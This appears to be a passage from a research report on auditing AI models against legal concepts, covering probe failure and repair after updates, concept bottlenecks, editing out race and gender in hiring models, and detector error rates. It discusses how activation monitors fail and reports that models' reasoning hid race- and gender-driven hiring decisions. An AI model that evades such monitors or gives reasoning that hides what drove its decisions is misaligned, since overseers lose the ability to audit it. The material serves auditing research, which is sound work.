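A mapping that two analysts agree on can still stop working when the company updates the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small chat models and tested them, unchanged, after 12 kinds of update. These included quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

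Large drops occurred in about 2% of cases after quantization and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. Their frequency also varied by concept. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes for private data, 36% for probes for harmful requests, and 8% for probes trained on XSTest, a set of prompts that contrasts dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. An auditor therefore can't assume that the other probes still work because one does.

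The models had usually not lost the concept. When Duan trained new probes on a sample of the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was still there but in a different direction. That made it possible to repair the old probes without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both versions and fitted a matrix *A* that turns the new activations *h′* into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then reads

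*w*·(*Ah′*) = (*A*ᵀ*w*)·*h′*,

which amounts to giving it a new direction, *A*ᵀ*w*. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan's definition of a repair was lenient, since recovering half the lost AUC was enough, but the privacy probes returned almost exactly to their original scores.

Tsatsos (2026) reports more encouraging results in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, which applied probes for harmful requests from four base models to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's output. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The rotation may have had little effect on AUC because a probe is unaffected by changes at right angles to its direction.

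Tsatsos also used XSTest, the source of Duan's most durable probes, so the choice of concept may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also tested probes on XSTest, and the AUC of their probes fell by 0.08 to 0.10 after one small model was trained further to refuse requests.

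### A stable AUC with many more false alarms

AUC can also miss a failure that matters greatly to an auditor. If an update adds 0.1 to every score in the earlier example of ten conversations, the order stays the same, so AUC remains 0.83. But an ordinary conversation that scored 0.4 now scores 0.5, above the threshold of 0.45, so precision falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found the same effect in real updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and left it there. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and all 18 probes would have met Duan's criteria.

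In the first nine comparisons, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This takes little work and no new labels, but the company has to keep the prompts and know that the model has changed. The company also needs labelled harmful examples to find out how many harmful prompts the probe still catches.

### Moving to a different model

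Replacing a model with one from another developer is a harder test, because the two may not have the same number of activations. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) ran 600 neutral sentences through each of 30 pairings of six models and used them to fit a rotation from one model's activations to the other's.

Probes for properties of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over guessing when moved to another model. A sycophancy probe, which predicts whether a model will change its answer to match the user's opinion, did much worse, with its AUC falling from 0.82 to 0.62. This was partly because the models gave in on different prompts, so the labels for one were often wrong for the other. Manipulation is also something the model does, so an auditor who moves a manipulation probe to a new model would need fresh examples of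 that model's behaviour.

A close match on neutral text also poorly predicts whether a probe will transfer. Methods more flexible than rotation matched the 600 sentences better but transferred the probes less well.

Sparse autoencoder features have similar problems. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study in which autoencoders trained on base models worked almost as well on the chat version of Mistral-7B, but poorly on the chat version of a small Gemma model. Tsatsos also cites later work in which features remained relevant after chat training but became active in different patterns. A feature's old label could then become inaccurate. Unrelated models can even have different sets of features, as happened with the two reverse-engineering factors in the trade-secret study.

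### How ontology matching handles new versions

People who maintain ontologies have dealt with updates for much longer. Gross, Hartung and colleagues (2012), in *How do Ontology Mappings Change in the Life Sciences?*, matched three pairs of ontologies automatically in each of ten half-yearly versions. They measured change as

(links added + links removed) / (all links in either version).

If an alignment of 100 links loses 10 and gains 15, the change is 25/115, or 22%. The anatomy alignment changed little, but the molecular biology and chemistry alignments changed by 10% to 80% between versions. A matcher that also compared the names of parents and children was the least stable, because a change to any of those names could alter its result. More than 80% of the changed concepts did not affect the links, mostly because the alignment did not cover them.

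Matching an ontology with its own next version is much easier than matching two independent ones, because most of the content stays the same and concepts in the life sciences usually keep their identifiers (*Rule-based Generation of Diff Evolution Mappings between Ontology Versions*, 2010). In *OM4OV*, Qiang, Taylor and Wang (2024) sort concepts into remaining, updated, new and deleted. They found that ordinary matching systems, including their own Agent-OM, were poor at detecting updated concepts, which are the ones most likely to leave an old link working but wrong.

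Running the matcher again would discard any corrections that experts had made. *Evolution of biomedical ontologies and mappings* (Groß, Pruski and Rahm, 2016) describes ways to carry the old links forward. One method combines them with links between the old and new versions of the ontology, and leaves a person to decide where the combined relation is unclear. Another takes a list of changes, such as the division of "limb" into upper and lower limb, and applies a rule for each kind of change. In tests on three large medical ontologies, these methods achieved F1 scores of 90% to 94% against the alignments that experts later released, and the second method did especially well. Groß and colleagues still want experts to check the results.

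Duan's repair resembles the first method, since it combines an old link (from the concept to a direction) with a new one (from the updated activations to the old ones). But experts who update an ontology alignment can start from a list of changed concepts, whereas fine-tuning can shift activations throughout a model and leaves no such list. Duan therefore trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before anyone tested the updated model. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them this way found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did.

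## Building a concept into a model, or editing it out

An update can break a probe because nobody decided in advance where the model would store the concept. Instead of searching for the concept, a developer who controls the model can reserve a place for it during training, or edit the model so that the concept no longer affects its decisions. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, argues that developers should design concepts into language models rather than recover them afterwards, because only some of the same features return when researchers train a sparse autoencoder again from a different random start.

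### Concept bottlenecks

Li and Huai (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that a concept bottleneck model works in two steps. The first step scores the input *x* on a list of named concepts, *c* = *g*(*x*). The second computes the decision from those scores alone, *y* = *f*(*c*). A model for car accident claims might score "ran a red light" and "was speeding", then use the two scores to decide who was at fault. An auditor can read the scores, change one and see whether the decision changes. The drawback is that people have to label the training examples for every concept as well as for the final decision. Li and Huai instead have language models supply the concept labels, and account for how uncertain each label is.

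The bottleneck can still let other information through, a problem known as leakage. (*Concept frustration* (2026) cites a 2022 paper on it by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez.) Suppose the model scores "ran a red light" at 0.97 for women who ran one and 0.93 for men who did. Both scores mean "yes", but a second step with a cut-off of 0.95 would find only the women at fault. The auditor would think the decision was based on red lights, although the driver's sex had determined it.

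Rounding each score to 0 or 1 leaves less room for leakage, because eight rounded scores allow only 2⁸ = 256 combinations. But rounding also discards uncertainty about whether the light was red. Leakage can still occur if the first step makes more mistakes about one sex than the other. An auditor can test for it by trying to predict the driver's sex from the concept scores and then from the correct concept labels. If the scores predict it better, they contain information besides the concepts.

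### A language model for insurance claims

Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, built a bottleneck for an insurer whose staff must decide fault using approved concepts, not a driver's gender or nationality. They started with a BERT model trained to sort accident statements into "liable", "not liable" and "split liability". Two outside companies labelled 2,000 other statements for eight concepts chosen by an expert, such as "claimant's vehicle took no defensive action".

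The new model splits a statement into sentences and computes an embedding for each. It compares these with a prototype for each concept, which is the average embedding of the sentences people labelled with it. The closest sentence gives the concept its score *s*ᵢ, and the total for outcome *k* is

Σ *W*ₖᵢ*s*ᵢ.

The expert set every weight *W*ₖᵢ to +1 or −1. Training could change a weight's size but not its sign, so evidence that the insured driver was at fault could never count towards "not liable".

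| Model | Accuracy, insurance | Accuracy, beer reviews | Concept ranked first, insurance | Concept ranked first, beer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 68.7% | 84.2% | – | – |
| Separate sentences, prototypes learned without labels | 63.3% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Separate sentences, human concepts | 60.8% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 44.3% |
| Whole text, human concepts (attention version) | 64.5% | 85.1% | 17.3% | 20.4% |

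Kenny and Shah report an average loss of 7.34 percentage points between the first and third rows, which they call the regulation performance trade-off. But most of that loss appears in the second row, before any human concepts are introduced. Reading each sentence in isolation lowered performance by 4 to 5 points, and the human concepts and fixed signs lowered it by about 2.6 more. On beer reviews, one version with human concepts beat the original model, although its concept scores were poor. Using approved concepts may therefore reduce performance by less than 7.34 points, at least for a classifier of this kind.

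It is less clear whether the model really uses the approved concepts. The right concept ranked first for fewer than half of the labelled sentences. Kenny and Shah consider this good because the two labelling companies agreed with each other only 61.2% of the time, and they treat that rate as the ceiling for any model. But a model could score higher. If two annotators are each right 78% of the time and make different mistakes, they agree with each other about 61% of the time, while a perfect model would agree with each of them 78% of the time.

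The concepts are also very close to the verdict. Kenny and Shah chose "insured vehicle liable" over "insured vehicle ran a red light" because the broader concept would generalise better. An auditor therefore learns that the model found the driver liable because a sentence suggested the driver was liable. Kenny and Shah report no test for leakage and do not round their scores.

Eight of the insurer's claims adjusters each worked through eight statements, four with the system's help and four without. They took an average of 110 seconds with help and 123 without, a small difference given how much their times varied. The statistically significant result comes from comparing the five adjusters who were faster with help to the three who were slower, and groups chosen that way are almost guaranteed to differ. The adjusters made only one mistake, so the study could hardly show an effect on accuracy.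 When they had help, they saw the model's verdict and the highlighted sentence together, and Kenny and Shah acknowledge that either could have caused the difference.

### Reshaping a trained model, and building larger ones

Besides extracting hierarchies from image and text models, Schwalbe and colleagues tried to impose a chosen one on the finished models without retraining them. For each pair of images *x* and *x′*, from classes *C* and *C′*, they set a target distance:

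α × (distance between the two images) + β × (distance between *C* and *C′* in the chosen hierarchy) − γ × (original distance between the two classes).

The first term preserves the model's own geometry, the second pulls it towards the new hierarchy and the third weakens the old one. A standard program finds positions that roughly fit these distances, and a small network learns to move any embedding from its old position to its new one.

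Schwalbe and colleagues tested this by swapping two of ten classes, for instance putting "automobile" where "frog" had been. Averaged over ten swaps, the four models remained at 59% to 85% of their original distance from the target, so most of the mismatch was still there. Accuracy at matching images to class names fell by 17 to 21 points; for CLIP, it fell from 94.6% to 73.2%. They call the loss moderate. However, the swaps made the hierarchy deliberately bad by putting a frog among the vehicles, for example, and a sensible hierarchy might reduce accuracy less.

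Newer work has built concepts into much larger models. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) describes ConceptLM, which predicts a "concept" for each chunk of four tokens as well as the next token. Its developers trained versions with up to 1.5 billion weights from scratch and added concept prediction to Llama-3.1-8B. The concepts are codes that the model learns for itself, so they would need matching to legal terms, as sparse autoencoder features do.

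Shani's survey found human-defined concepts at every stage of building a language model, from training to checking its output. But few projects use them as training targets, and those mostly cover named entities and word meanings. No shared benchmark compares the approaches. Shani warns that fixing concepts too early may erase distinctions a model would otherwise have learned. This risk matters most for open-textured terms such as "purposefully manipulative". Shani also warns that a built-in concept needs as much proof that the model represents it as a discovered one does.

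### Removing a direction

Editing a concept out starts with finding its direction. The usual method takes the average activations for two groups of inputs, such as résumés with typically Black names and typically White names, and subtracts one from the other. If *u* is that difference scaled to length 1, the simplest edit is the same removal that tests whether a detector's direction affects the output:

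*h′* = *h* − (*h·u*)*u*.

This sets every reading along *u* to zero, which may be far from anything the model normally produces. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that it left some models unable to give valid answers. They instead move each reading to the midpoint *b* between the two groups' averages:

*h′* = *h* − (*h·u* − *b*)*u*.

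Suppose *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and the groups' average readings are 2 and 4, so *b* is 3. A résumé with activations (5, 2.5) has a reading of 5. The first formula changes its activations to (2, −1.5), with a reading of 0, and the second to (3.8, 0.9), with a reading of 3. Karvonen and Marks apply the second formula for race and for gender, at every token and in every layer.

After the edit, the two groups' averages no longer differ along *u*, but the model may still represent race in other ways. An earlier method, LEACE, makes the two groups' average activations identical, so no linear probe can tell the groups apart. Karvonen and Marks divide each number in the difference by that activation's standard deviation before scaling the difference. This did less damage to the Gemma-3 models, but *u* no longer points along the line between the two averages, so part of the difference can remain. They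 say they aim to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, not to delete the concepts from the model.

### Race and sex in hiring

The researchers took 111 real résumés from people in information technology and asked models whether to interview each candidate. They submitted each résumé under different names and pronouns and measured the gap in interview rates. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

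With simple prompts, the four open models the researchers tested had gaps of no more than about 2 percentage points. The gaps grew when the researchers added a real employer's name, location and description of its culture to the prompts, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With Meta's description, Mistral Small's gap rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

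The models' written reasoning did not reveal this. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Removing names would not have been enough either, because when the researchers replaced them with membership of a college alumni group, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

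The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1, including in the college test. The college result is good evidence that the edit generalises, because the directions came from short artificial scenarios that didn't mention colleges. The table also shows side effects on general knowledge (the MMLU exam questions) and on the share of all candidates the model would interview.

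| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The interview rates are for the realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. With equal numbers in each group, raising the less favoured group's rate to match the other's increases the average by half the gap. The largest gap in the study was 15 points, so closing it this way would add at most 7.5 points. The edit must also have made this model more lenient towards candidates in general, which an employer would want to know before using it.

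Other audits mostly agree on the direction of the bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, and most of them also favoured women. One of the newest, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap by race or gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also describes pro-female scoring as widespread, but cites one study in which ChatGPT reproduced the masculine framing of job advertisements. We therefore can't infer much about whom one model favours from a direction found in another.

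### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking requirement that excludes one group more than another without sufficient justification. The law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer (2026) gives the example of requiring employees to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it.

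The closest EU equivalents of disparate treatment and disparate impact are direct and indirect discrimination, but the match is not exact. Disparate treatment generally requires proof of a discriminatory motive, while direct discrimination does not. An employer can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the requirement is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In a US disparate impact case, the employer must show that the requirement is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

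An internal direction for sex does not prove disparate treatment. A model needs some representation of sex to write "she" and "her" correctly in a letter to a candidate, and it could have one without using it to choose whom to interview. The paired résumés are better evidence, because only the name and pronouns differ. Changing the race and gender directions nearly closed the gaps, so those directions probably carried much of the effect. Under US law, a court would still have to connect the model's behaviour to an employer's motive.

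Removing the direction does not rule out disparate impact. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 15 of 100 female applicants can lift 100 pounds, and a model selects everyone who can. Women's selection rate is a quarter of men's, below the four-fifths that US guidelines use as a rule of thumb for adverse impact. If an engineer removed every trace of sex from the activations, the model would still select the same 75 people, because it selects only on lifting ability. Whether that is lawful depends on whether the job involves lifting 100 pounds, and the engineer cannot learn that from the activations.

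Many requirements fall between a name and a lifting test. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that adverse impact can arise even when employers withhold protected characteristics from a system, and that career descriptions encode gender. Such proxies can work in two ways. A model may infer race from a college and then act on race, as seems to have happened with Howard and Morehouse, and the edit can reduce that effect. Or it may value something more common in one group, such as an unbroken work history, without representing the group. The edit would not change that, and only the selection rates of actual applicants would reveal it.

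### Could the edit itself be discrimination?

An engineer has to use race to remove its influence, because finding the direction that represents race requires sorting examples by race. The edit then changes each candidate's activations by an amount that depends on how strongly they signal race, and it moves activations on opposite sides of the midpoint in opposite directions. A candidate who would have got an interview without the edit could argue that they were rejected because of their race.

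US law offers some support for that argument. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, has prohibited employers from adjusting the results of employment tests based on race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial make-up of those who did well. The Court held that an employer may do this only with strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact.

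An employer could defend the edit as a way to prevent unequal treatment. The same formula applies to everyone, no one enters a candidate's race, and two people with identical résumés become more likely to get the same answer. Removing names from applications has the same purpose, and few people would call that a racial preference. *Ricci* also allows employers to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The employer could say it chose the edit before anyone applied, although a claimant could reply that the edit runs again on every application.

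The defence seems stronger for the edit that Karvonen and Marks tested, because they judged it by whether identical résumés got equal treatment. An employer that adjusted *b* separately for each group until interview rates matched would be applying different standards by race, which is close to what the 1991 rule forbids. The law also protects members of every group, so Black and female candidates might complain about the edit, which mostly removed an advantage they had in these models.

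### US enforcement in 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law in employment, although the law has not changed. Executive Order 14281 aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then ended its disparate-impact investigations. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic-appointed commissioner, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools with inherent biases.

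On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact was unconstitutional. The main objection, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, is that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. Under the opinion, workers would have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative, according to the National Law Review. The opinion also found that EEOC guidelines encouraging voluntary race-conscious hiring preferences violate equal protection, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) explains. The EEOC has since rescinded those guidelines. An employer that described its edit as a way to increase minority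 hiring would therefore take a greater risk than one that described it as a way to treat identical résumés alike.

Crowell & Moring point out that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still be liable for disparate impact. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses that private plaintiffs and state agencies can continue to bring claims. Gao and colleagues note that in June a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims to proceed against Workday, whose screening software allegedly discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

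The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which tell employers how to show that a test is job-related. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Employers could still defend a test as a business necessity, but they would no longer have the standard way of proving it. A separate proposal would end the federal requirement to keep records that allow analysis of hiring by race and sex. An employer that stopped keeping these records could still look for a race direction in its model, but it could no longer calculate the selection rates that a disparate-impact claim depends on.

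## What the matching record predicts for AI models

No task in the ontology-matching contests uses a neural network's activations, so the contest scores cannot serve as error rates for an audit. The same kinds of mistakes may still occur in an audit, to the extent that matching two ontologies resembles matching a law's concepts to a model's internal representations.

### What the two problems share

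In both cases, the two sides developed independently. Legislators wrote the AI Act without looking at any model's activations, and nobody trains a language model to follow the Act's categories. The two sides therefore divide their subject at different levels of detail, and many true links connect a concept to one that is broader, narrower or only partly overlapping.

People and programs often overstate such links. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (Rovai, 2026) linked the Information Exchange Standard (IES), a vocabulary for sharing data across government, to ontologies of buildings, energy and other subjects. A program checked each link against the hierarchies on both sides. Of the 90 links a matcher proposed, 56 were overstated, typically because they equated two concepts when one was broader. After a human review, 35 of 94 links were still overstated. The reviewer could judge whether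 two concepts belonged together but could not see that the hierarchies made one broader than the other.

Zhang and Ashley found a similar pattern in sparse autoencoder features. Besides the two reverse-engineering factors, "available from public sources" and "disclosed by the plaintiff in a public forum" also shared a best feature. This happened in both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, which come from different developers. The shared feature is probably broader than either factor, since both factors concern information that outsiders can get.

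The two sides can also differ in what they describe. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares the AI Act with NIST's risk framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It argues that most existing mappings don't adequately account for differences in legal status, whom the rules govern and what counts as a risk, and that these differences determine when a mapping "silently fails". The gap between the manipulation ban and a probe is wider, because the ban governs companies and depends partly on events outside the model.

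### Where they differ

Matching is harder for AI models because their activations have no names. BFO, an international standard for very general categories, identifies its concepts by number, and Rovai's matcher proposed only two links between it and IES. Neither was judged an equivalence on review. People can look up the definition of a numbered BFO concept, but activations have no definitions. Labelled examples can partly replace names, as the nearly perfect probes for all 26 trade-secret factors show, but the result then depends on the labels.

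Another disadvantage is that many legal concepts come in degrees. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs, or make judgments or take actions that did not reflect their own values, and rated the severity of each risk. An ontology usually treats membership as yes or no, so anyone who turned these ratings into a legal category would have to decide whether moderate cases count. A probe's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, does not settle this because it estimates how likely a label is to apply, not how severe the case is. A conversation that scores 0.9 is therefore not necessarily more manipulative than one that scores 0.7.

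The third disadvantage is that no reference alignment exists between regulators' concepts and activations. *AspisAI* (2026) shows how useful one can be. A language model proposes links between standards, and a separate program accepts only those consistent with NIST's published references and flags the rest as probable hallucinations. The program may reject a correct link that NIST's references do not support, but it does not rely on the language model's confidence. A list of correct directions would be harder to reuse, because each model needs its own. Zhang and Ashley's labelled passages worked for all three of their models, but they had to report 78 locations, one for each factor in each model.

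The AI case is easier in one important respect, because an auditor can experiment on the model. The auditor can test a probe on new contrast pairs, as Villuri and colleagues did, or change a direction in the model's activations and see how the output responds, as Karvonen and Marks did with résumés. People who disagree about what a concept in an ontology covers have only the text its developers wrote. Changing a direction gives stronger evidence of its effect than any contest can provide about a link. Neither experiment can establish what the law means by "manipulative", though.

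Theory also gives a reason to expect some concepts to translate well. *Natural Latents* (2025) proves that when two learners make the same predictions about their environment but use different internal concepts, one learner's concept will translate into the other's under certain conditions. Roughly, several separate parts of the data must each reveal the concept, and the concept must account for whatever those parts have in common. The temperature of a room is an example, because a thermometer in any corner reveals it. An urgent tone might also qualify, since many sentences in a conversation can reveal it. The boundary of "significant harm" probably doesn't qualify, because lawmakers and courts decide where it lies.

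The matching record therefore suggests that detectors will do well when the alternatives are unrelated and much worse when they are closely related. Wilinski's links between scientific topics and Denamganaï's tests of activation descriptions both fit this pattern. Legal disputes are usually about closely related concepts, such as hard selling and manipulation.

### Three links in a row

Suppose that each of the three links in a concept mapping (the labels, the detector and the finding) is right 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. All three are then right in

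0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or 73% of cases. In another 2.7%, exactly two links are wrong. Two errors can cancel out in a yes-or-no finding, so the finding itself could be right in up to 76% of cases, sometimes by luck.

If the links' errors are correlated, the whole chain can be right more than 73% of the time. It is right 90% of the time if all three links always fail on the same cases, and 70% if no two ever fail on the same case. But correlated errors are also harder to notice, because when a probe repeats the annotators' mistake, the test marks it as correct.

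The 90% figure may be optimistic for the labels. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether the chatbot's responses to people in distress were desirable. If two clinicians are each right with probability *p* and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so *p* is between 82% and 87%. With 85% for the labels and 90% for each of the other links, the chain is right 69% of the time.

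Review helps if reviewers find mistakes that others missed. If they corrected half of the errors in each link, every link would be right 95% of the time and the chain 86%. A company could also avoid some of the links by making a narrower claim. It could claim only that its probe agrees with a published set of labels in 90% of cases, and leave the regulator to decide whether the labels fit the law and what consequences a flag should have.

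### Twenty-six concepts at once

A law usually contains many concepts, and a compliance report may depend on all of them. If each of 26 concepts is mapped correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all are correct is

0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.26.

On average, 1.3 of the mappings are wrong. Each mapping would have to be right 99.8% of the time for the whole list to be right 95% of the time.

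Shared features in the trade-secret study would barely change this result. In Qwen3-1.7B, the 26 factors had 24 different best features. If factors that share a feature were always right or wrong together, the chance of a perfect list would rise only to 0.95²⁴, or 29%. A shared cause of error, such as an ambiguous labelling manual, could matter much more. In the extreme case, where all 26 mappings are right or wrong together, the list would be entirely right 95% of the time and entirely wrong otherwise. The average number of errors would still be 1.3, but checking a few concepts would then reveal the failure.

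Narrower claims and review can each help too. If the company relied on only five of the concepts, the chance that all five mappings were right would be 77%. The chance would also be 77% for the full list if reviewers found and corrected four out of every five wrong mappings.

Testing concepts one at a time can miss conflicts between them. Rovai linked IES to three building ontologies, and each set of links passed a logical test. When he combined the three sets, five concepts in one of the ontologies, Brick, could no longer have any members. IES and Brick used "floor" in different senses. The problem appeared only when a third ontology, BOT, supplied rules about which concepts exclude each other, and removing one link fixed it.

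The law often has rules that prevent two concepts from both applying, although activations contain no such rules. For example, one trade-secret factor applies if the plaintiff took security measures and another if the plaintiff took none. If an auditor runs detectors for both factors on the same passage and both respond, the auditor knows that at least one is wrong, even without a label for the passage.

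### One hundred violations in a million conversations

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common violations are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations. If a company runs it on a million conversations, 100 of which are violations, it correctly flags 95 and raises 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

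| Violations per million | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

Nobody knows the rate of illegal manipulation, but related problems are rare. OpenAI estimated that one in 10,000 ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting a user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

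When violations are this rare, a company cannot estimate their number from the number of flags. If the false-alarm rate were 1.01% instead of 1%, there would be about 100 more false alarms, as many as there are violations. Missed violations are also hard to find. The detector misses five among about 990,000 unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none. The company would have to test the detector on violations it constructed itself.

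The false-alarm rate must also be measured over the right unit. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of replies and its errors are independent, it flags at least one reply in 39% of harmless conversations with 50 replies. Errors within a conversation are probably correlated, which would make this figure lower. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets thresholds for whole sessions because a single false flag can interrupt legitimate work.

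A second stage of review can remove most of the false alarms. If the second stage had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 violations and 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, raising precision to 47%. But the conversations that mislead the first detector may well mislead the second. The best language model that Lushnei and colleagues tested accepted 27% of false links. A reviewer with the same accuracy would confirm about 78 violations and 2,700 false alarms, and precision would be only 2.8%.

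The second stage should therefore use different evidence from the first. Rovai's two checks worked well together for this reason. The comparison of hierarchies removed all 526 unintended changes to the meaning of the original ontologies, while human review alone left 73. But only the human reviewer noticed that "element" meant a part of a building in one ontology and something far more general in the other. For manipulation, a first stage could read activations and a second could check the chatbot's statements against booking or account records. User ratings would be a poor second stage, because Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more positively than average.

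A company may also not want to pay to send every conversation to a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system that accepts a probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and passes the rest, about 8%, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. A regulator could not copy this design unchanged, because the highest scores, which would lead to the most serious accusations, would get no review.

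Narrower claims reduce false alarms but cover less. Wilinski's most reliable links, those with a similarity of at least 0.95, covered only 1.6% of the topics. Lowering the cut-off to 0.85 raised coverage to 36.5%, but about half of the links were then wrong. A company can also run its detector on only some conversations. Suppose 80 of the 100 violations occur in 50,000 conversations about relationships. Running the detector on those alone would find 76 violations and raise about 500 false alarms, a precision of 13%, but it would miss the 20 violations that occur elsewhere.

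### Rules for reporting a mapping

The first rule is to state how two matched concepts are related, because readers may otherwise assume that they are equal. NIST's five options are subset, superset, equal, intersecting and unrelated. NIST also asks for the reason behind each link, which can be similar wording, similar meaning or similar results when someone carries out both requirements. To claim similar results for a probe, researchers would need evidence from changing the model's activations.

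NIST also recommends documenting who will use a mapping and why. A probe that is good enough to select conversations for review may not be good enough to support a fine. Scoring should also take into account whether the relation is correct. In the contest's pharmacogenomics task, Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues use one score that counts any link between the right records and another that counts only those with the right relation. An auditor who reported both scores would show how much of a detector's success comes from finding the general subject.

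The second rule is to publish a reference set. For AI models, the set should consist of labelled cases rather than directions, so that others can use it with other models. It should include close neighbours of the concept, the individual annotators' votes and the version of the law they applied. Some cases should stay secret, or developers will tune their detectors to the published ones.

The third rule is to report error rates by concept. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best single features for the trade-secret factors had a median AUC of 0.961, which would hide the weak mapping for restricted materials from anyone relying on that mapping. Untested concepts need their own category. Rovai's program, for example, marks a link as "nothing compared" when the hierarchies offer no evidence for or against it.

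An invented company that follows these rules might publish this record:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal concept | "Purposefully manipulative" technique, with the version of the guidelines |
| Detectors | Two probes on one named version of the model |
| Relation | Overlapping: includes some mild appeals to guilt that may be lawful, and leaves out flattery |
| Intended use | Selecting conversations for human review |
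| Reference set | 2,000 cases, each with three annotators' votes |
| Appeals to guilt | Misses 8%, wrongly flags 0.4% of other conversations |
| False urgency | Misses 21%, wrongly flags 1.5% of other conversations |
| Closest neighbour | Wrongly flags 12% of honest warnings about real deadlines |
| Not tested | Conversations in languages other than English |

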